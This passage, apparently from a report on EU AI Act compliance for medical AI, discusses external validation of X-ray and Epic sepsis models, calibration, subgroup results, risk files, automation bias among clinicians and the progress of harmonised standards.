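Some of this drop may come from labeling errors, because computer programs had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports. In one Boston case, the report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and the program recorded pneumonia. If two collections contain different labeling errors, a model can score lower at the second hospital because some of its correct answers are counted as wrong. The study also provides the X-ray company with little evidence about pneumothorax in Spain. The Spanish data contained only 48 pneumothorax images after processing, so about five would have ended up in the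 test set.

Tissue images also contain signs of which hospital they came from. Many companies now build pathology tools by adapting foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, to their own tasks. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten and found that the models' internal representation of an image predicted its hospital more accurately than its tissue or cancer type. When a classifier built on such a model got the cancer wrong, it tended to confuse the slide with slides of other cancers from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Correcting for differences in staining and between hospitals did not remove the drop in performance.

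A random split would hide this problem, since each hospital's slides would be in both the training and the test set. Holding out whole hospitals would reveal it. Neither method would reveal that the X-ray software had learned to recognise chest drains, because patients with a pneumothorax get drains at every hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation in this field tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital records software, had supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals, where it regularly scored each inpatient's risk. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and got 0.63. At the threshold they used, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the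 patients it flagged went on to have it.

The researcher Karandeep Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's definition had little clinical use, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

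*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a later study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the timing matters. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried.

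Testing at another hospital would not have been enough to catch this failure. At Michigan, an outside hospital, the model scored 87% with no restriction on timing, which is better than Epic's own figures. The team also needed doctors to judge when a prediction is still useful.

A model's accuracy also depends on the hospital. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of Epic's original sepsis model and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic's figures aren't always too high,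 however. For its model of general deterioration, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version beat the old one in all four systems, and its performance fell only slightly when the study counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

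Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, then showed how much a model's measured performance depends on whether it is evaluated per stay or per prediction. They tested the new version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first gave each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked the model hour by hour, asking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also muted further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

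Tuttle and colleagues argue that the method with one score per stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. It ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis received earlier in their stay, and patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alerts. The researchers concede that the hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window. The drop may also be unusually large in this study's data. Wong and colleagues got between 0.75 and 0.85 for individual predictions over 12 hours, but each of their hospitals had tuned the model to local patients, and the hospitals near Boston had not. If Article 15 applied to this product, the company could honestly declare either 0.86 or 0.62, because the article lets the provider choose the measure.

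### Damaged images and missing data

External validation is slow and needs other hospitals to cooperate, but a team can run a stress test in an afternoon by altering images it already has. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international guideline for medical AI, recommends that developers first list what may vary in practice, including equipment differences, machine faults, and inconsistencies in how people acquire and label data. The X-ray team could then rotate its test images, blur them, change their brightness or compress them, and record how quickly sensitivity falls.

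The team still has to decide how much blur is realistic and how large a fall in performance is acceptable. The test result can also mislead, because X-rays from another hospital differ from the team's own in many small ways besides blur, including some that nobody thought to simulate.

The Act covers deliberate attacks separately, in Article 15(5). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. The tests differ, though. To simulate an attack, the team searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the software give the wrong answer. A model that handles ordinary blur well can still fail this test.

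For a sepsis tool, which works from tables of patient data, the team would delete some of the values and check whether the predictions stay accurate. Deleting them at random is simplest, but hospital data are rarely missing at random. A doctor who isn't worried about a patient doesn't order a blood culture, so a missing result is itself informative. A model can learn to rely on that information, as the original Epic model may have done, and random deletion wouldn't show whether it does.

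Tests of medical language models often have little to do with clinical work. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in practice. Most of the others used tricks that a clinician or patient normally wouldn't. Such tricks are relevant to security, but a company that tests only for them won't find out how its model handles the incomplete referral letters it will receive every day.

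### Results for different groups of patients

An average can hide a group of patients for whom the software works badly. Suppose half of 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, and the software flags 98 of the 100 with a drain and 80 of the 100 without. The overall sensitivity is 89%, but it is only 80% for the untreated patients, those without a drain. The team can discover this only if someone has recorded which images show a drain.

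Reporting results separately for each group takes many more cases. The company in the earlier example would need 278 X-rays with a pneumothorax from every group, and few teams will have that many. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the new Epic model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in patients over 69. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%.

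Those results also show that a model can "work worse" for a group in different ways. The model missed more cases among young patients, but its AUROC was higher for them, at 0.87 against 0.75 for the oldest patients. It ranked young patients well but seldom gave them scores high enough to trigger an alert. A lower threshold for young patients would catch more of their cases, but whether that is worth the extra false alerts is a clinical question.

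The usual groups may also be the wrong ones to test. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. It differed by only 2 percentage points between men and women. They then had an algorithm sort the images into 15 groups by features that the computer models had picked up, and sensitivity across those groups ranged from 10% to 98%.

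That range is partly an artefact. The algorithm also used the model's own predictions to form the groups, so it could put images with high scores together. In such a group, the model will find nearly all the enlarged hearts but also raise many false alarms. The group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the discovered groups and from 0.82 to 0.88 across the recorded ones, so there is still a gap, but a much smaller one.

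Bissoto and colleagues could explain some of the groups by pacemakers, tubes or the angle of the image, but could not explain others. Sensitivity differed by 24 points between two groups with similar recorded characteristics, including many tubes and other devices. A company that found such a group would know that something was wrong but not which patients to warn hospitals about.

Another way to divide patients is by clinical history. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used notes from earlier hospital stays to estimate each patient's risk of having a disease before the X-ray. Models tended to do worse on patients with a higher prior risk. Performance fell further when the researchers compared sick and healthy patients with almost the same prior risk. The models may have been inferring a patient's history from the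 image, or these cases may simply be harder to tell apart. The researchers couldn't rule out either explanation. Either way, a good average score is weaker evidence of how a model performs on high-risk patients than a hospital might assume.

### Calibration and abstaining

If the X-ray software displays a probability, the team should check its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match the actual share of cases. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The team sorts the images into bins by predicted probability and calculates

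ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b, N is the total number of images, p_b is the average predicted probability in the bin, and o_b is the share of its images that show a pneumothorax. A perfect result is zero.

A low ECE can hide a large error in one bin, as another invented example shows. Out of 1,000 images, the software gives 900 an average probability of 0.2%, and 2 of them show a pneumothorax. It gives the other 100 an average of 60%, but only 18 of them show one. The error is almost zero for the first bin and 42 points for the second. Because the second bin contains only a tenth of the images, the ECE is about 0.04, which looks good. Yet the radiologist mostly pays attention to those 100 images, where the probabilities are on average more than three times too high. Software that gave every image a probability of 2% would have an ECE of zero, but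 it would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish images that show a pneumothorax from those that don't.

Calibration also depends on the hospital. If the company calibrates its software where 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, its probabilities will tend to be too low in a unit where 10% do. The new Epic model's scores are not strict probabilities, but they have a similar problem. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system studied by Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Local tuning may account for part of the difference, but a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could still get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients.

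Finally, the company can let the software abstain, for example when an image is too blurred or the score is close to the threshold. This is sensible if a radiologist then reads the image promptly. But abstaining makes the software look more accurate, because difficult cases drop out of the calculation. The X-ray team should therefore report how often the software abstains, and how many of those images show a pneumothorax.

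The new Epic model has a rule of this kind. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored its scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This exclusion removed 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

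## Turning accountability into records, roles and human oversight

After the X-ray team has its test results, someone has to decide that a sensitivity of 93% is good enough, and may have to defend that decision after a patient has died. In the strict sense, accountability means having to answer for a decision to someone who can object and impose consequences, but people also use the word for three related ideas. Responsibility for a task means that the task is yours to do. The engineer who checks the labels has that responsibility, even if only the company's director answers to the authorities for a bad data set. Traceability means that records let someone reconstruct what happened. Legal liability means having to compensate people for harm, and it doesn't always require a bad decision. According to the website Agent Liability EU, the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 sets strict liability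 for software defects, so an injured patient doesn't have to prove carelessness.

The EU ethics guidelines mostly use "accountability" in the strict sense. Their accountability requirement covers audits, reports of harmful effects, openness about trade-offs and redress for people a system has harmed, while traceability comes under transparency. NIST combines accountability and transparency in one characteristic because nobody can hold an organisation to account without information. Its Govern function also recommends clear roles, which concern responsibility for tasks.

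The AI Act uses "accountability" in that last sense too. *Article 17* in the European Commission's edition requires an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. A company could try to comply with a chart of job titles, but IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, warns companies that use AI against relying on such a chart as proof of human oversight. It prefers a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

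### One hazard, from the risk file to the event log

For a development team, accountability mostly means keeping linked records. In an invented example, the records start with a risk file, where the company lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each problem is, and what it has done about it. One entry is that the software fails to flag an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax.

A patient whose pneumothorax the software misses can be worse off than in a hospital without it, because the software moves other images forward. At the lower of the two thresholds discussed earlier, it flags 116 of every 1,000 X-rays, so that patient can end up behind people who arrived later. A radiologist who has come to expect a flag on every collapsed lung may also read the unflagged image less carefully.

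The company can estimate the risk in two steps. The software misses 2 pneumothoraces per 1,000 X-rays. If the miss seriously harms one in 20 of those patients, the risk per X-ray is

2/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

A hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year should then expect five such patients. The first number comes from tests, but the second is a doctor's estimate, and the file should name that doctor.

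Next, the company reduces the risk, writes down what the software must do and tests it.

| Record | Entry for the missed pneumothorax | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk file | No flag, so the image may wait longer; serious harm in 1 of 10,000 X-rays | Risk manager and a radiologist |
| Requirements | Flag at least 90% of pneumothoraces on bedside X-rays from outside hospitals; delay no unflagged image by more than 60 minutes | Head of product |
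| Tests | 364 of 400 flagged (91%; 95% interval 88% to 93%); longest delay in a simulated night shift 48 minutes | Test engineer |
| Version control | Model 2.3, training images version 11, test images version 5 | Head of data |
| Release | Remaining risk accepted, with reasons | Medical director |
| Event log | Image number, time, score 0.31, threshold 0.40, no flag, model 2.3 | Nobody; the software writes it |

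The software passed with a measured sensitivity of 91%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be 88%, which would fail. The test engineer can report this risk but shouldn't be the one to accept it. If the medical director signs the release record and gives the reasons for accepting the risk, an investigator knows whom to ask.

Version control has to cover data as well as code. If the team corrects 200 labels and retrains, the same code produces a different model. If someone later moves 50 test images into the training set, tests on those images are no longer independent.

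If a hospital reports a missed pneumothorax, an investigator can use the log to find the model version, then trace its tests, the requirement they checked and the person who accepted the remaining risk. The log doesn't show whether a radiologist was on duty or had opened the image. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight.

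*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) made an early proposal for organising such records while the AI Act was still a draft. It observed that the draft gave companies no specific starting point for practical work. It proposed four standard documents, or "cards", covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation. Developers could fill them in as they worked, and outsiders could audit them. An existing German catalogue of more than 100 pages was organised by type of risk, so a developer with a question about data had to consult all six of its risk dimensions. Brajovic and colleagues interviewed certification bodies and tried their cards on three use cases. The cards would hold much of what is in the table, but the proposal left out governance within the company, including who signs.

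### Weighing injuries against rights

Device companies usually manage risk according to ISO 14971, an international standard that requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk exceeds those criteria and the company can't practicably reduce it further, the company may weigh it against the clinical benefit. For the X-ray software, that means comparing the harm to patients who wait longer with the benefit to patients whom doctors treat sooner. The estimates may be poor, but both the harm and the benefit concern patients' health.

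Osborne Clarke's edition of the AI Act defines risk as the familiar combination of the probability and severity of harm. But *Article 9* in the European Commission's edition covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and doesn't mention clinical benefit. The Act allows the company to merge the two in one procedure, but the company still has to decide how to compare an injury with an infringement of rights.

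Suppose the team can release either of two versions and tests both on 100 men and 100 women with a pneumothorax. Version A detects it in 95 of the men and 85 of the women. Version B detects it in 88 of each. Version A misses 20 patients and version B misses 24, so a company that counts injuries would choose A. Choosing B for the sake of equality would mean detecting three more women but missing seven more men. Under ISO 14971, the company can record that version A harms more women than men, since a missed pneumothorax is a physical harm, but the standard gives no weight to equality itself. Article 9 requires the company to consider discrimination but doesn't specify how many additional missed patients equal treatment is worth. Lawyers might also disagree about whether version A discriminates unlawfully.

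Privacy is even harder to measure in clinical terms. Keeping logs for ten years would help investigators, but it would also mean storing data about every patient for that long, even though the software would have handled nearly all of their cases correctly.

Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, tried to compute such trade-offs. A panel of experts first sets a limit for each ethical requirement, such as transparency or non-discrimination. The lower the limit, the stricter the requirement. Each risk gets a likelihood and a severity from 1 to 6, and a formula combines them into one value. Brayé and colleagues tested three formulas: the average of the two, their product, and likelihood times severity squared. The experts also estimate how strongly each risk bears on each requirement. A set of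 risk values is acceptable if, for every requirement i,

Σ (m_ij × q_j) / Σ m_ij ≤ c_i

where q_j is the value of risk j, m_ij is the strength of its link to requirement i, c_i is the limit, and both sums run over all risks. Because reducing risks costs money, the program doesn't push every value as low as possible. It looks for the acceptable solution in which the smallest risk value is as high as it can be. The experts can then use these values as targets when they choose safeguards.

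The researchers generated 810 artificial problems with up to 500 risks and 400 requirements, and compared three kinds of solver. The constraint-programming solver, which rules out combinations that break a condition, was the fastest. It solved every type of problem in under a second with the average or the product, and finished 77 of 81 problem types within the five-minute limit with severity squared. Computing time is therefore not the obstacle, but the limits and links in these tests were random numbers. A real company would still need experts to agree on them, and someone would have to give the program a scale for comparing injuries with rights.

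The formula also has a weakness. Its best possible result always equals the strictest limit, whatever links the experts chose, and the team could have worked this out without a solver. A weighted average is never lower than its smallest value, so the smallest risk can't exceed the strictest limit, and setting every risk to that limit satisfies all the conditions. If the limit is 6 for safety and 9 for non-discrimination, the best result is 6.

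An average can also hide a serious risk. If a missed pneumothorax scores 12 and two minor risks score 3 each, all with equal links to safety, the average is 6 and the software passes. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, so the company would need to check the missed pneumothorax separately.

The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, part of a guide to the Act for engineers, treats Article 9 as mostly out of scope for engineering practice. Yet in the example above, the 90% sensitivity and the 60-minute limit came from the risk file.

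### Automation bias and the duty of awareness

The Act relies on people to catch the remaining risks. Under *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition, the company must enable the people who oversee the system "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Experiments can test whether this awareness helps.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to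 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and the high error rate makes it hard to predict the effect of a real product.

Experience protected readers better from AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI. With so few readers, the difference between the groups is uncertain.

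AI can improve accuracy on average even when its users show automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to detect an increase. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse.

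The most reassuring figures come from a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But these are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of observations, for example, the 0.2% would mean that pathologists adopted one in ten of its errors. The mammography figures cover only cases with wrong advice, so the two sets of results differ less than they appear to.

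A warning alone is probably not enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased AI advice. A warning in the manual might therefore make nobody safer, even if it counts as compliance. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

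Design changes can also create new problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withholds its answer when it is likely to be wrong. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own and 53% with the AI's answer. When the AI withheld its answer, they were right 62% of the time, but they missed more patients who had the condition, which is more dangerous than a false alarm when the condition is a collapsed lung.

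*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. This could catch a false alarm, but when the X-ray software misses a pneumothorax, it produces no flag for the clinician to confirm.

The company could instead turn the duty into a performance requirement. It could show radiologists X-rays on which the software had missed a pneumothorax, and require that those using the software overlook hardly more of them than those working without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share overlooked from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 readings in each group. If twenty radiologists per group each read the same ten X-rays, the readings wouldn't be independent, so the company would need more than 200. An outsider could check the result of such a study, but Article 14 doesn't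 require one.

### What the hospital needs from the company

*Article 26* in the European Commission's edition gives the hospital its own duties, but the hospital can fulfil most of them only by using what the company prepared before sale. The left column of the table follows the article. The right column lists what those duties would require of the X-ray company in practice, only some of which the Act states explicitly.

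| The hospital must | So the company should prepare |
| --- | --- |
| Follow the instructions | A clear statement of which patients and X-ray machines the software is for |
| Assign competent people to oversee the software | Training cases that include the software's known failures, and a way to switch it off |
| Monitor how it works | Baseline accuracy figures and a display of current results |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Logs that hospital staff can search and export |
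| Suspend use if it has reason to suspect a serious risk, and report serious incidents | A contact for reports, and a reading list that works without the software |

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on monitoring. For the European Society of Radiology, 14 experts voted on draft recommendations and adopted 12. They want companies to supply a monitoring platform on the day a hospital starts using a product. The platform should show baseline accuracy with a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and companies should review the results with hospitals periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months. The company is mainly responsible in law for monitoring after sale, but the experts want each hospital to organise its data collection centrally instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer.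 In an earlier survey by the society, only 29% of respondents who used such products considered themselves familiar with the rules.

Hospitals may also want to test the software on their own patients first. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) recommend this as good practice in *The EU AI Act* and describe a fictional cancer centre that runs 100 of its past cases through a new system. For the X-ray software, 100 consecutive images would contain only about two cases of pneumothorax, so the company could tell hospitals how many confirmed cases to collect and how to choose them.

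Competence is harder to hand over. The hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Yet the Act's separate duty to promote AI literacy, as amended in 2026, doesn't require companies or hospitals to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The hospital also remains free to organise its own staff. Suppose the instructions require radiologists to read every unflagged X-ray within an hour, but the hospital has one radiologist on duty at night for three wards. The hospital would be answerable for ignoring the instructions, and the company might be too if it should have foreseen this misuse.

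Dennstädt and colleagues also tell hospitals to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use any high-risk system, which goes further than the law. *Article 27* in the European Commission's edition requires this assessment only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), and the X-ray software is high-risk under Article 6(1). A hospital may still need a data protection assessment, but the AI Act doesn't require the hospital to check whether the software works equally well for its male and female patients. Before the software reaches patients, the company is mainly responsible for checking this, through its risk file.

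## Technical standards as the intended source of the missing detail

The EU legislature intended technical standards to supply detail that the AI Act leaves out, such as what "appropriate" means. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements", which describe in general terms what a product must achieve, and standards bodies have written the technical detail. Before that, member states tried to agree on the detail themselves, which could take years for a single type of product. For example, toys for small children must by law have no parts they could choke on. Under the matching standard, the toymaker checks whether a part fits inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, and anyone with the cylinder can repeat the test.

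If AI standards turned out like that, Bakumenko and colleagues would have looked for engineering steps in the wrong document, and the open wording of Articles 9 to 15 would matter much less to the X-ray company.

### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* counts six steps: a request from the Commission, drafting, a public enquiry, a formal vote, publication, and the Commission's assessment and citation.

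The Commission sent its first request for AI standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. These are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. The AI Act was still a proposal then, so the Commission later replaced the request to match the final text. The replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

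CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The committee can't adopt existing international standards automatically, because the Commission wants them used only where they fit the Act's purpose. Some well-known risk management standards, for instance, help an organisation protect itself, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people affected by the organisation's products.

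National bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft during the enquiry. A formal vote on the revised text normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary exception for AI. If the enquiry's outcome is positive, the organisations skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

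The European Commission checks each requested standard twice. It assesses the draft before the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), and reviews the published standard before citing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. The citation creates the presumption of conformity. A company that ignores the standard cannot rely on that presumption when persuading its notified body that it complies.

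The Commission can write the detail itself, in what the Act calls common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that neglect fundamental rights or don't match the request. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, and a company that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The legislature meant common specifications as a fallback. In a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), it says that before turning to them, the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard. The Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel" in its own request, so blaming the standards bodies for a delay would be awkward. It does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for high-risk AI.

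### Where the standards stand in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard cited so far. It concerns the X-ray company's procedures under Article 17, so the company can't yet rely on a cited standard for its data, error rates or logs.

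The table starts from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet by Luxembourg's standards authorities. More exact dates come from the seller iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, and from the German standards body DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | Latest stage found in these listings |
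| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | Draft listed for January 2027 |
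| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | 15 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Evaluation of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

Robustness is missing from the table because it is unclear which project, if any, now covers it. In 2025, DIN listed a single planned part on accuracy and robustness. That part's number now belongs to transparency, though DIN still shows the old title above the new description. Accuracy is now a separate project whose title doesn't mention robustness. The Luxembourg data sheet has no European robustness project among its main entries, so JTC 21 either has a smaller one or hasn't started one yet.

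The quality management standard was cited about a year after its enquiry opened. At that pace, the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity would be ready around the middle of 2027, well before the duties for medical devices begin in August 2028. To meet that date, the accuracy standard would have to reach its enquiry by the summer of 2027, a year after work on it began. Even if it did, it would come too late to shape a product launching in 2028, because the company would already have collected its images and chosen its measures.

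The standards bodies have missed two deadlines. The first request set a deadline of April 2025. The Commission's second request, dated 23 June 2025, set a deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks later. That request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the publication date iTeh lists for the logging standard, so the Commission will presumably have to extend the request.

The European Union says in recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus that late standards and late national preparations made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The legislature thus more or less admits that complying from the Act's text alone is difficult, which supports Bakumenko and colleagues.

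### Whether the finished standards would contain engineering steps

The Commission's request calls for technical specifications of safety and performance requirements and, "where applicable", for testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. A standard that met this request in full would contain engineering steps.

On accuracy, though, the Commission asks for specifications that ensure "an appropriate level", repeating the wording of Article 15. It wants the standards to make providers select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. It also wants tools and metrics for particular kinds of AI system, but only "where justified". Sector-specific detail is optional. The standards must at least offer a range of technical solutions, from which the manufacturer chooses according to the product's intended purpose. For human oversight, the request also refers to a section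 for specific requirements on sectoral detail, but that section contains none.

The opening pages of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) are public. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The X-ray team would have to write down how many seriously harmed patients per 10,000 X-rays it considers acceptable, and the standard would give it no figure for comparison. The table of contents lists a three-page clause on testing, with headings for a test plan, real-world testing and reports. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which could help a company weigh injuries against discrimination, but it is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it.

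Because a standard of this kind consists mostly of process duties, the presumption of conformity could make it harder for a notified body to object to a company's choices. If the company sets a lenient limit on missed cases, documents its reasons and follows every clause, the notified body can still object under device law, which requires the benefits to outweigh the risks. But it would have less room than before to object under Article 9, because the company has followed the procedure that the Commission accepted. Much would depend on how strictly the final text treats the evidence behind a company's criteria, which the draft covers in another informative annex.

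The draft on computer vision comes closest to prescribing engineering steps. Its scope, in iTeh Standards' *M/613*, includes definitions of evaluation methods and requirements for implementing the metrics and for the technical resources used in the evaluation. This could be directly useful for the X-ray software, which is a computer vision system. For example, the standard could make companies in every sector report the confidence interval that Article 15 doesn't require. However, the scope lists no minimum results, and the document gives guidance on selecting a method, so developers apparently still choose the method themselves.

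The quality management standard is less surprising, since it deals only with procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that harmonised standards help "turn regulation into usable engineering practice". It describes EN 18286 as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation that is "not specific to any sector".

The accuracy project may have lost a feature that medical companies could have used. DIN's 2025 description of the joint part on accuracy and robustness included "a method to contextualize" the general requirements for particular domains or applications. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* doesn't mention such a method in its description of the new accuracy part. These descriptions are only a few lines long, though, so JTC 21 may still include one.

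The European Commission's Joint Research Centre described what the standards should be like in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Centre wants a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sectoral additions only when strictly necessary, yet expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They are probably right about thresholds but seem too pessimistic about methods of measurement, as the example of the confidence interval suggests.

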